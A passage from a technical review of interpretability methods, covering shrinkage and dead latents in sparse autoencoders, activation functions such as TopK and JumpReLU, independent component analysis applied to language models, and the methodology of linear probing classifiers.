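The slope is −2(1 − z) + 0.2, which is zero at z = 0.9. The objective there is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, slightly better than the 0.2 at the correct answer, z = 1. Happy settled at 0.9 in the toy example for the same reason, since that objective was this one divided by two.

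For a true strength of a, the minimum is at a − 0.1, or at zero if a is below 0.1. Every active latent therefore shrinks by 0.1, which is 1% of a strength of 10 but half of a strength of 0.2. This shrinkage doesn't make the code any sparser, because the latents are still active. Raising λ to remove unwanted weak latents also shrinks all the wanted ones.

Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to the problem in sparse autoencoders in February 2024, calling it "feature suppression". Two months later, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured it by calculating how much an autoencoder's reconstructions had to be scaled up to best fit the activations. Reconstructions from autoencoders with an L1 penalty needed scaling up, and by more as the penalty grew. The paper calls the effect shrinkage and cites Tibshirani.

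In a different test, Gao and colleagues ran a trained encoder, froze the choice of active latents, and searched for better values for those latents alone. With an L1 penalty, the values tended to rise. With the k-largest rule, known as TopK in the language-model literature, they showed no tendency to rise or fall. This search is the inversion step that the 2013 k-sparse autoencoder leaves out, and Gao and colleagues list Maleki's algorithm among its precedents. The search noticeably improved reconstruction for TopK as well, so leaving it out makes reconstruction worse even where there is no shrinkage.

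### Separating selection from strength

A standard encoder uses one number to determine both whether a latent is on and how strong it is. Suppose a latent reads 1 when its feature is present and up to 0.3 when it is absent, because other features overlap with it. An encoder with a ReLU can remove the false activations by subtracting 0.3 from every reading, but this also reduces the true reading to 0.7. A separate threshold could instead set readings below 0.5 to zero and leave the 1 unchanged.

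The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues makes this separation with two sets of readings, which share their directions but differ in scale and offset. The first set determines which latents are on, and the second supplies their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first set. Because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, training also requires the first set to rebuild the activation by itself, which increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders removed shrinkage and typically needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy.

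Correcting the shrunken activations accounted for little of that gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary L1 autoencoder, froze its directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated version. The L1 penalty evidently did more harm by leading training to worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

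In a second paper, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, simplified the design to a single activation function:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent learns its own threshold θ, and the sparsity penalty counts active latents instead of summing their activations. Ordinary gradient descent can't learn θ, because a tiny change in it usually has no effect on the loss for a given input. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly with θ, and training can estimate its slope from the inputs whose pre-activations fall very close to θ. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones, and often slightly better.

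TopK also amounts to a threshold that changes with each input so that exactly k activations pass. Makhzani and Frey had mentioned such a threshold as a way to implement their rule.

The JumpReLU formula dates back at least to Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*. Their "truncated rectifier", TRec, outputs wᵀx if wᵀx > θ and zero otherwise, which is the same function. They noticed that autoencoders tend to learn large negative biases, and attributed this to the hidden units having to both select directions and determine how much of each to use. Ten years later, the Gated paper gives almost the same diagnosis, with the L1 penalty in place of the biases.

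The two methods use the function differently. Konda and colleagues gave all units the same fixed threshold, 1.0 in most experiments, and trained on reconstruction error alone. They removed the threshold at test time because they wanted codes for classifying images and had found that sparsity made classification worse. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, and its training loss also penalizes active latents. It keeps the thresholds after training because researchers want to interpret the sparse code.

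The 2024 papers differ in how much of this history they cite. The Gated paper cites neither Konda and colleagues nor Makhzani and Frey. It credits gated linear units, a component of language models, as the inspiration for its design, and traces the name JumpReLU to a 2019 paper by Benjamin Erichson and others on defending networks against adversarial attacks. Gao and colleagues cite both older papers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues state in *Jumping Ahead* that the function had appeared earlier as TRec, so its use in JumpReLU autoencoders is acknowledged repurposing. The Gated paper's diagnosis looks more like a rediscovery, although a missing citation can't prove that. The function also got its third name in ten years when Glen Taggart introduced it to language-model researchers as "ProLU" in 2024.

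### Dead latents in very large dictionaries

TopK removed the penalty and the shrinkage but not the dead units, which grew more common as dictionaries became larger. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty also had dead units. In Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens. In their test on GPT-2 Small with 2 million latents, up to 90% were dead without countermeasures. In their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, which used countermeasures, 7% were dead. Because the two figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the countermeasures alone.

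OpenAI used two countermeasures against dead latents. It started training with each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, whereas Makhzani and Frey's tied weights had kept them parallel throughout training. It also added an objective called AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of each activation that the live latents did not. For each input, AuxK uses only the dead latents with the largest readings, typically 512 of them. It has about 1/32 of the weight of the main objective and adds about 10% to the computation.

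Gao and colleagues did not use the 2013 schedule for k. They don't mention it when they discuss dead latents, where they cite recent work from Anthropic, whose "ghost gradients" resemble AuxK. Yet they had read the older paper closely enough to credit it for a minor finding about changing k after training. Their ablations compare the initialisation and AuxK, so we can't tell from them whether lowering k gradually would have been enough.

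In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that many latents are dead before training begins. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The difference came from the models' average activations. Suppose one entry of the activation is about 1,000 on every input while the others vary by about 1. A latent whose initial weight on that entry is 0.01 gets a constant boost of about 10, so it is on for every input. If the weight is −0.01, the latent starts about 10 below zero and no input can switch it on.

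Simon and colleagues measure the severity as γ, the size of the average activation divided by the typical size of deviations from it. They use γ, k and the number of latents to predict the share of latents that will be dead at the start. The predicted share is 98% for γ = 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value, with 64 active latents out of 8,192. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents that never made the top k was 0.89 across 454 combinations of model and layer. Subtracting the average activation before training cut the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. AuxK could not bring the share of dead latents below 75% in the worst cases, because it does little for latents that start far below zero.

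This mechanism probably doesn't explain OpenAI's 90% dead latents. GPT-2's γ is below 1, and Gao and colleagues had already set the autoencoder's initial offset to a typical activation. With 2 million latents and at most 32 active at a time, most latents receive no gradient, which is closer to the problem Makhzani and Frey described.

Makhzani and Frey's preprocessing may have spared them the other problem. They subtracted each pixel's training-set average from one set of images and whitened another, which also evens out the variance in different directions. Simon and colleagues found that whitening eliminates most of the dead units that remain after subtracting the average. Both steps were routine ways to prepare images in 2013, and Makhzani and Frey did not connect them with dead units.

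### Selecting across a batch

Fixing k has another drawback, which is that every token gets the same number of latents however much information its activation carries. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that a TopK autoencoder can't simply add a latent for "yellow" when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", since it has to switch another one off. (They found that autoencoders without a fixed k also lose latents in such cases, so the fixed count can't be the only cause.)

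In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax the rule by keeping the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n activations, so each activation uses k latents on average. In their tests, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace this selection with a fixed threshold so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

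*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), a follow-up to their k-sparse paper, had also selected across a batch, but separately for each unit. Each unit keeps its largest readings, for example the top 5%, and sets the rest to zero. A small batch with made-up readings shows how the three rules differ.

| Reading | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |
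| Input B | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Input C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each rule can keep three readings. TopK with k = 1 keeps the largest in each row (5, 3 and 0.6). BatchTopK keeps the three largest in the table (5, 4 and 3), which leaves input C with none. The winner-take-all rule keeps the largest in each column (5, 4 and 0.3) and is the only rule that continues to train latent 3.

Makhzani and Frey chose their winner-take-all rule partly because it updates every unit on every batch, so none can die. BatchTopK does not guarantee this, and Bussmann and colleagues train it with AuxK. Their nine references include the k-sparse paper but not the winner-take-all one. The omission matters less than it might seem, because Bussmann and colleagues wanted the number of latents to vary from one input to the next, while Makhzani and Frey wanted to control how often each unit is active.

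The older rule would also have been awkward at OpenAI's scale. Most of Gao and colleagues' experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens. Even if each of 16 million latents kept only one activation per batch, the average token would have about 120 active latents, several times the 32 that OpenAI used in many of its tests. The rule makes every latent active equally often, which suits small image features better than language, where some features occur in almost every sentence and others hardly ever.

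On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than both TopK and JumpReLU. It also had the lowest reconstruction error on the larger Gemma 2 2B. But when Bussmann and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less, except at the sparsest setting.

### What became of the original guarantee

Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which keeping the k largest readings is certain to pick the right units. It depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions (the absolute value of their inner product, when both have length 1). Suppose the input is an exact sum of k directions with positive weights, the largest being z₁ and the smallest zₖ. The selection is right whenever

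kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

The proof compares a lower bound on the readings of active units with an upper bound on those of inactive units. An active unit's reading is its own weight plus the contributions from other active directions that overlap with it, so it is at least zₖ − kμz₁. An inactive unit's reading comes only from overlaps and is at most kμz₁. The condition makes the lower bound at least as large as the upper bound.

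If all active weights are equal, the condition becomes kμ ≤ 1/2. For k = 32, the coherence can be at most 1/64, or about 0.0156. The Welch bound, a result from coding theory, limits how low coherence can go. For N directions in M dimensions, it can't be below

√((N − M) / (M(N − 1)))

One of OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small had 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, for which the Welch bound is about 0.036. No dictionary of that size can meet the condition at k = 32, regardless of training. Even in the best case, the condition allows at most 14 active latents, and if the strongest is ten times as strong as the weakest, it allows only one. The original experiments used 1,000 units, images of 784 pixels and k = 25. For those settings the condition requires a coherence of at most 0.02, and the Welch bound is about 0.017, so the bound does not rule out the guarantee.

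TopK may still pick the right latents in GPT-2, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof assumes that all overlaps add up in the worst possible way. The toy dictionary has a coherence of 0.8 and fails the condition even for k = 1, yet when only one feature is present, that feature always has the largest reading. TopK also selected the right features for the contented cat, with k = 2. It fails when cat and French are both present at strength 1. The readings are then 1 for cat, 1.4 for happy and 1 for French, so the network selects happy even though it is absent.

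With random directions, many of the overlaps cancel. For 32 equally strong features and a dictionary the size of OpenAI's, a rough calculation suggests that three or four of the 32 selected latents would be wrong. Trained directions could produce fewer or more errors. The theorem gives no guarantee at this scale, so researchers have to measure experimentally how often the selection is right.

Makhzani and Frey also used the theorem to argue that the learned dictionary must be sufficiently incoherent, because the selection succeeds once training has converged. This argument was weak even in 2013. The theorem shows only that low coherence leads to correct selection, and the converse doesn't follow. Their evidence that selection succeeded was low reconstruction error, which a dictionary with the wrong directions can also achieve.

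### Activation functions in use in 2026

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are all in regular use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers eight language models, uses TopK by default and the other two for comparison. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains with BatchTopK and switches to a threshold afterwards, as Bussmann and colleagues did. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, still uses AuxK to keep BatchTopK latents alive.

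JumpReLU is common in large public collections. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, their training included an extra penalty on latents that are active too often. *Jumping Ahead* had reported such latents as a weakness of JumpReLU and suggested changing the loss to address them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models. Transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, predict a component's output from its input, and most of the public ones in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also use JumpReLU.

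Researchers still include the plain ReLU with a sparsity penalty in comparisons. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests it alongside JumpReLU and two forms of BatchTopK, and anneals k over the first 1% of training, similar to the 2013 schedule but shorter. Researchers also keep proposing new activation functions. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses one based on sparsemax, which lets the number of active latents vary with the input without a preset k.

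The choice of activation function may matter less than the rest of the training recipe. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures how much removing a single latent harms a model's predictions. With dictionaries of equal width on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing JumpReLU latents did slightly more damage than removing TopK latents, but the opposite was true in an earlier comparison across different models. The median effect was also about four times as large in one set of JumpReLU autoencoders as in another set trained with a different recipe.

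## Independent component analysis and the effect of a weak baseline

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders find features by rebuilding activations from a few directions at a time. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for directions along which the data have an unusual distribution. One of the 2023 papers that popularized sparse autoencoders compared them with ICA, and the autoencoders performed better. ICA was then little used in work on language models until Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argued that the comparison had relied on a poor implementation.

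### Separating mixed signals

The standard illustration of ICA is the cocktail party problem. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. The weights are unknown, but ICA can usually recover both voices if they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other. Bell and Sejnowski separated mixtures of up to 10 speakers this way in *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution* (1995).

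*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible, and presented it as an extension of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA removes correlations, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if a pair of numbers is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the two numbers are uncorrelated, but whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero.

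The algorithm that researchers later used on language models is FastICA. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe it in three steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average.
2. Whiten the data, which means transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. Find the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian, that is, least like a bell curve.

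Whitening puts the directions of independent sources at right angles, so only a rotation is left to find. The third step looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian, which works because of the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a coordinate that mixes several sources usually looks more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source.

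Excess kurtosis is a common measure of non-Gaussianity. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally large, as one would expect of a feature absent from most text.

Take a source that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise equals +a or −a with equal probability. Its variance is 1 if a² = 20, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. The average fourth power is then 0.05 × 20² = 20, and the excess kurtosis is 17. Along a direction at angle θ between two such sources, the excess kurtosis is

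17 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The excess kurtosis equals 17 when the direction coincides with either source, and falls to 8.5 at 45 degrees, where the two sources contribute equally. Rotating the direction to increase kurtosis therefore leads to one of the sources. An equal mixture of 100 such sources has an excess kurtosis of only 0.17, which is why a random direction in activation space can look almost Gaussian.

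ICA fails if the sources are Gaussian. Two whitened Gaussian sources form a round cloud, and every rotation gives coordinates that are Gaussian and independent, so ICA cannot identify the original pair from the data. It can tolerate one Gaussian source, because the others determine its direction. Classical statistics mostly assumed Gaussian data, and Hyvärinen and Oja think this is probably the main reason ICA research took off so late.

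If cat and happy were the only features in the toy example and occurred independently, ICA would find the reading vector that isolates each one, up to sign and scale. Unlike a probe, it would not need labelled examples.

### Two warnings from the original literature

Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. If one value in a sample of 1,000 lies 10 standard deviations from the mean, it alone adds 10 to the average fourth power. A direction that is otherwise Gaussian would then have an excess kurtosis of about 9, more than the equal mixture above. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can serve as the basis of a measure for ICA, including some that are robust to outliers. FastICA commonly uses the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which grows far more slowly than a fourth power. For each component it repeats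 the update

w ← average of x tanh(wᵀx) − (average of 1 − tanh²(wᵀx)) × w

and rescales w to length 1. The parallel version updates all components together and makes them perpendicular again after each round. It stops when none of them still changes direction noticeably.

Hyvärinen and Oja also warned that the success of independent component analysis can depend crucially on preprocessing suited to the application. Both warnings are relevant to language models, where a few tokens have activations many times larger than the rest.

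### How ICA differs from a sparse autoencoder

Standard ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, the same limit that led researchers to drop principal component analysis.

ICA also has no sparsity target. A token generally gets a nonzero score on every component, and researchers look at the largest scores. The scores are signed, and strongly positive and strongly negative scores on the same component can correspond to different things. If there are as many components as dimensions, the scores can be used to reconstruct the input exactly, but so could the scores from any invertible matrix.

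In practice, ICA and sparse coding can give similar results, because a sparse variable usually has high kurtosis. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* notes that maximising kurtosis on natural images produces edge-like filters, as sparse coding does.

Overcomplete ICA allows more sources than dimensions. The matrix that mixes the sources then has no inverse, so knowing the directions isn't enough to calculate how strongly each source is present. That requires a further step, such as running a solver used in sparse coding.

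Independence is a doubtful assumption for language, because words about money and words about banks tend to occur together. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that when the assumption fails, independent component analysis still finds highly non-Gaussian directions, but these are the results of projection pursuit, a statistical technique from 1974 that searches for interesting projections of data without assuming that the data came from underlying sources.

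Language researchers had some evidence that such directions were useful. In 2023 Hiroaki Yamagiwa and others applied ICA to word embeddings. In 2024 Tomáš Musil and David Mareček evaluated the components of such embeddings with an automated version of the intruder test used in SPINE.

### The comparison of 2023

*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post from the summer of 2023, was the first report on ICA by the team behind the 2023 comparison. The team used an explain-and-predict test much like the one O'Neill and colleagues later ran on GPT-2, and scored each direction by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On a layer of 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M, ICA's directions scored no better than single neurons. But the team had fitted ICA on only about 65,000 activations, so a feature present in one token out of 10,000 would have appeared six or seven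 times.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fitted ICA on about 4 million activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds. They used less data than for the autoencoders because ICA converged slowly. Averaged over 150 features per method, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but were only comparable to ICA's in layer 4 and barely better in the final layer. ICA was the best of the alternatives, ahead of principal component analysis, random directions and the model's own coordinates.

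An appendix explains why ICA did relatively well. Interference from many other features should be roughly Gaussian, so a real feature should stand out by its heavy tails. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by correlating interpretability with kurtosis. The correlation is given as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table, which is weak either way. They also cite a 2019 result by Qing Qu and others that finding a sparse, overcomplete dictionary can be recast as finding directions that maximise a sum of fourth powers. For whitened data, this amounts to maximising kurtosis.

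Despite this, the paper's second main test did not include ICA. That test measured how many features one must edit to change whom a sentence refers to, and the comparison was with principal component analysis and an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. According to Liu and Han, later evaluations with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also used mainly principal component analysis as the classical baseline and did not systematically evaluate ICA.

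### Making FastICA work on language models

Liu and Han traced the 2023 baseline to an unoptimised FastICA pipeline from scikit-learn, a general-purpose library, running on ordinary processors. The 2023 team had looked for a version that ran on graphics processors but had not found one that worked. Liu and Han adapted one and made three changes to the procedure:

- **Row normalisation.** They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening, so that a few huge activations cannot dominate the fit.
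- **A relaxed convergence rule.** Standard FastICA accepts a fit only when every component has settled. If that fails, they accept the fit when 95% of components have settled, and mark the rest as unstable.
- **Refitting.** If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

They fitted a million activations from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers to measure the effect of the first two changes.

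| Accepted layers (total iterations) | Raw activations | Normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Every component must settle | 2 (3,492) | 8 (3,107) |
| 95% is enough if that fails | 6 (2,954) | 10 (2,741) |

Together the changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut iterations by 21.5%. Part of this gain comes from relaxing the rule for accepting a layer, which with raw activations raises the count from 2 to 6 without making the slowest components any more stable. Convergence is also poor evidence that the components mean anything. With only 1,000 activations, barely more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions, normalised fits met the strict rule in 9 layers, one more than with a million activations.

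Row normalisation addresses the problem that Hyvärinen and Oja warned about in 2000. Liu and Han cite the 2000 paper for the method, but they motivate row normalisation with recent findings about outliers in transformers and call its success surprising. They openly reused an old algorithm and seem to have partly rediscovered the advice that came with it.

### What the components respond to

Liu and Han also fitted ICA to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, directions from public sparse autoencoders were clearly less Gaussian, and ICA's directions were the least Gaussian. ICA's result is unsurprising because it optimises for non-Gaussianity. The autoencoder result is more informative because the autoencoders were not trained to find non-Gaussian directions.

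To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 stable ones at random from each model. Annotators proposed a label for each and tested it on new prompts, some that should activate the component and some that should not. They labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence. A second annotator checked those 127 labels and found 121 supported and the other 6 partly supported. Liu and Han did not test autoencoder latents or random directions in the same way, so the results can't show that ICA's components are easier to interpret than either.

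Many of the labels are simple. One GPT-2 component responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. For the idealised source used earlier, excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, where p is the share of the time the source is active, so a value of 298 would mean it is active on about one token in 300. A Gemma component that marks a reference back to one of two alternatives has an excess kurtosis of only 9.8.

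This pattern was general. Liu and Han measured how many of the preceding tokens a component needs before it responds, and found that components with higher kurtosis needed fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. They suggest that this explains the link between kurtosis and interpretability reported in 2023, because a component triggered by one word is easy to describe from a few examples. If so, some of the apparent advantage of non-Gaussian directions comes from how easy they are to label, and high kurtosis is a poor guide to abstract features.

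### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han compared the methods on two SAEBench tests, splitting each signed component into a positive and a negative feature. Sparse probing selects the k features that best separate, for example, world news from other news, and trains a linear probe on those features alone. ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders on all three models and consistently beat principal component analysis. It also beat smaller autoencoder dictionaries on the one Gemma layer where Liu and Han tested them.

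The second test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features most associated with one class and checks whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes. ICA did better than the public autoencoders when the benchmark removed a small or medium number of features. As the number grew, the autoencoders matched ICA and in some cases did better.

Dictionary size probably contributes to this result. ICA gives at most 768 components for GPT-2, whereas a public autoencoder has tens of thousands of latents, so each component accounts for a larger share of the activation and removing one has a larger effect. Liu and Han caution against relying on this test alone, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin which found that the test can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

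The directions found by the two methods partly overlap. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the autoencoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Most matches were moderate, with a typical similarity of 0.44 and a range of 0.10 to 0.75 across the 50 audited GPT-2 components. By a rough calculation, the best match from a dictionary of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.15, so the typical match is well above chance, but the weakest are no better than chance.

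The methods also differ in how activity spreads over a sentence. In a sentence about a trip to the bank, ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash", while autoencoder latents mostly peaked on single tokens or very short spans.

### How much the weak baseline mattered

Liu and Han present ICA as a way to take a first look at a model and decide where a larger dictionary is worth training, not as a replacement for sparse autoencoders. The largest models they studied have about 2 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether FastICA would converge as well on much larger ones. They studied only embeddings and the residual stream, and they leave steering a model's behaviour with ICA components to future work.

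They show that ICA should have been tested better, but not how much the poor implementation lowered its score in 2023, because they used different models and measures and did not repeat the original test on Pythia-70M. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the 2023 result, since they fitted ICA to each layer using a million activations, a quarter of what Cunningham and colleagues had used for the residual stream. Poor convergence is a more plausible explanation, because fits to raw activations met the strict convergence rule in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. But most components had converged in another four layers, so a fit that fails the rule may still contain many usable directions.

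In the 2023 results, ICA matched the autoencoder in one layer and was close behind in another, a better performance than its later neglect suggests. Researchers who wanted many thousands of features had a separate reason to pass it over, since standard ICA cannot return more components than dimensions. ICA also didn't save computation at the time. An autoencoder for Pythia-70M took under an hour to train on one graphics processor, while ICA converged too slowly to use all the data. ICA's lower computation needs became important later, with autoencoder collections such as Gemma Scope, which took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

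ICA is therefore only a partial example of a method wrongly set aside after a weak test. The stronger criticism is that later evaluations kept principal component analysis as the classical baseline even though ICA had beaten it in 2023. Running the improved FastICA on Pythia-70M with the original scoring would show how much of the autoencoder's early lead came from the earlier ICA implementation, and would take very little compute on a model that small.

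## Probing classifiers and their use as safety monitors

Sparse coding, autoencoders and independent component analysis all return directions that researchers then have to interpret. To train a probe, researchers first choose a property and label examples of it. Between 2016 and 2022, language researchers found several ways a successful probe can mislead. Safety researchers have since adopted probes to look for lies and to screen requests to commercial models.

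### Training and reading a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a reading vector, b is a number, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers run labelled examples through a trained network, store the activations from one layer, and adjust w and b, but not the network, until the probabilities fit the labels. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new examples.

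In the toy example, the reading vector (1, −0.75) gives a score of 2 for the sentence about a contented cat and 0 for a happy sentence without a cat. With a bias of b = −1, the probe's probability of "cat" is 0.73 for the first sentence and 0.27 for the second.

Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. A layer can lose information about the picture but can't add any, so they explained the improvement by saying that later layers put the information into a more convenient form. Similarly, a printout of the bytes in a photo of a lion contains at least as much information as the photo, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the photo.

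*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, traces the idea to two language papers from 2015, one by Arne Köhn and one by a group including Abhijeet Gupta, which trained classifiers on word vectors. Yossi Adi and others extended it to sentence vectors in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016). Later papers nonetheless often credit Alain and Bengio with the first linear probes.

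*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced a standard set of ten tests, from sentence length to the tense of the main verb. The target verbs in the tense test had not been targets in training, so a probe couldn't just memorise that "ran" is past tense. But even a crude sentence vector, the average of the sentence's word vectors, did very well. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could usually be right without finding the main verb.

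### Present, readable or used

People have used successful probes to support three different claims: that the activations contain information about a property, that a linear classifier can read this information, and that the network uses it.

A linear probe can fail to detect a property even when the activations contain the information that determines it. Suppose an activation has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and the property being probed holds when they are equal. The activation determines the answer, but no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe gets at most three of the four right, while a small neural network can get all four.

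A powerful probe's accuracy may depend little on how the network organised the information. If the activations still identify the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of the inputs. Probing alone also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

### Checking what the probe learned by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn on its own. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun", to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. The tags were unrelated to the network's training, and a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and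 memorising its tag.

They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

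The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the large one is almost as accurate on random tags, which it can only memorise. In a test of grammatical links between words, a probe with one hidden layer was even slightly more accurate on random links (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Using far fewer hidden units helped limit this memorisation, but dropout, the most popular method, didn't reliably help.

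Selectivity can also change which layer of a network appears to represent a property better. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

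Tiago Pimentel and others objected to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because such a task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The ideal control probe therefore only memorises tags, which makes the task unlike real language. Pimentel and his co-authors proposed a different control, but Belinkov reports that later work found the two controls almost equivalent. He also notes that random tags suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences.

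*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about a seventieth of a bit when p is 0.99.

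Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message length has to account for that as well. In the simpler of the two versions, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using predictions to compress them. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next block, and they repeat this with larger and larger blocks. If the activations make the property easy to learn, the predictions become good early and the total message is short.

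A probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's first layer reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. Description length was also stable across ten probe settings, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for settings that made their probes selective.

### Removing a property to see whether behaviour changes

A highly selective probe may still detect information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe on one of these networks identified tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on ordinary sentences. Much of the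 information came from the pretrained word vectors the network started with. When a similar network started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

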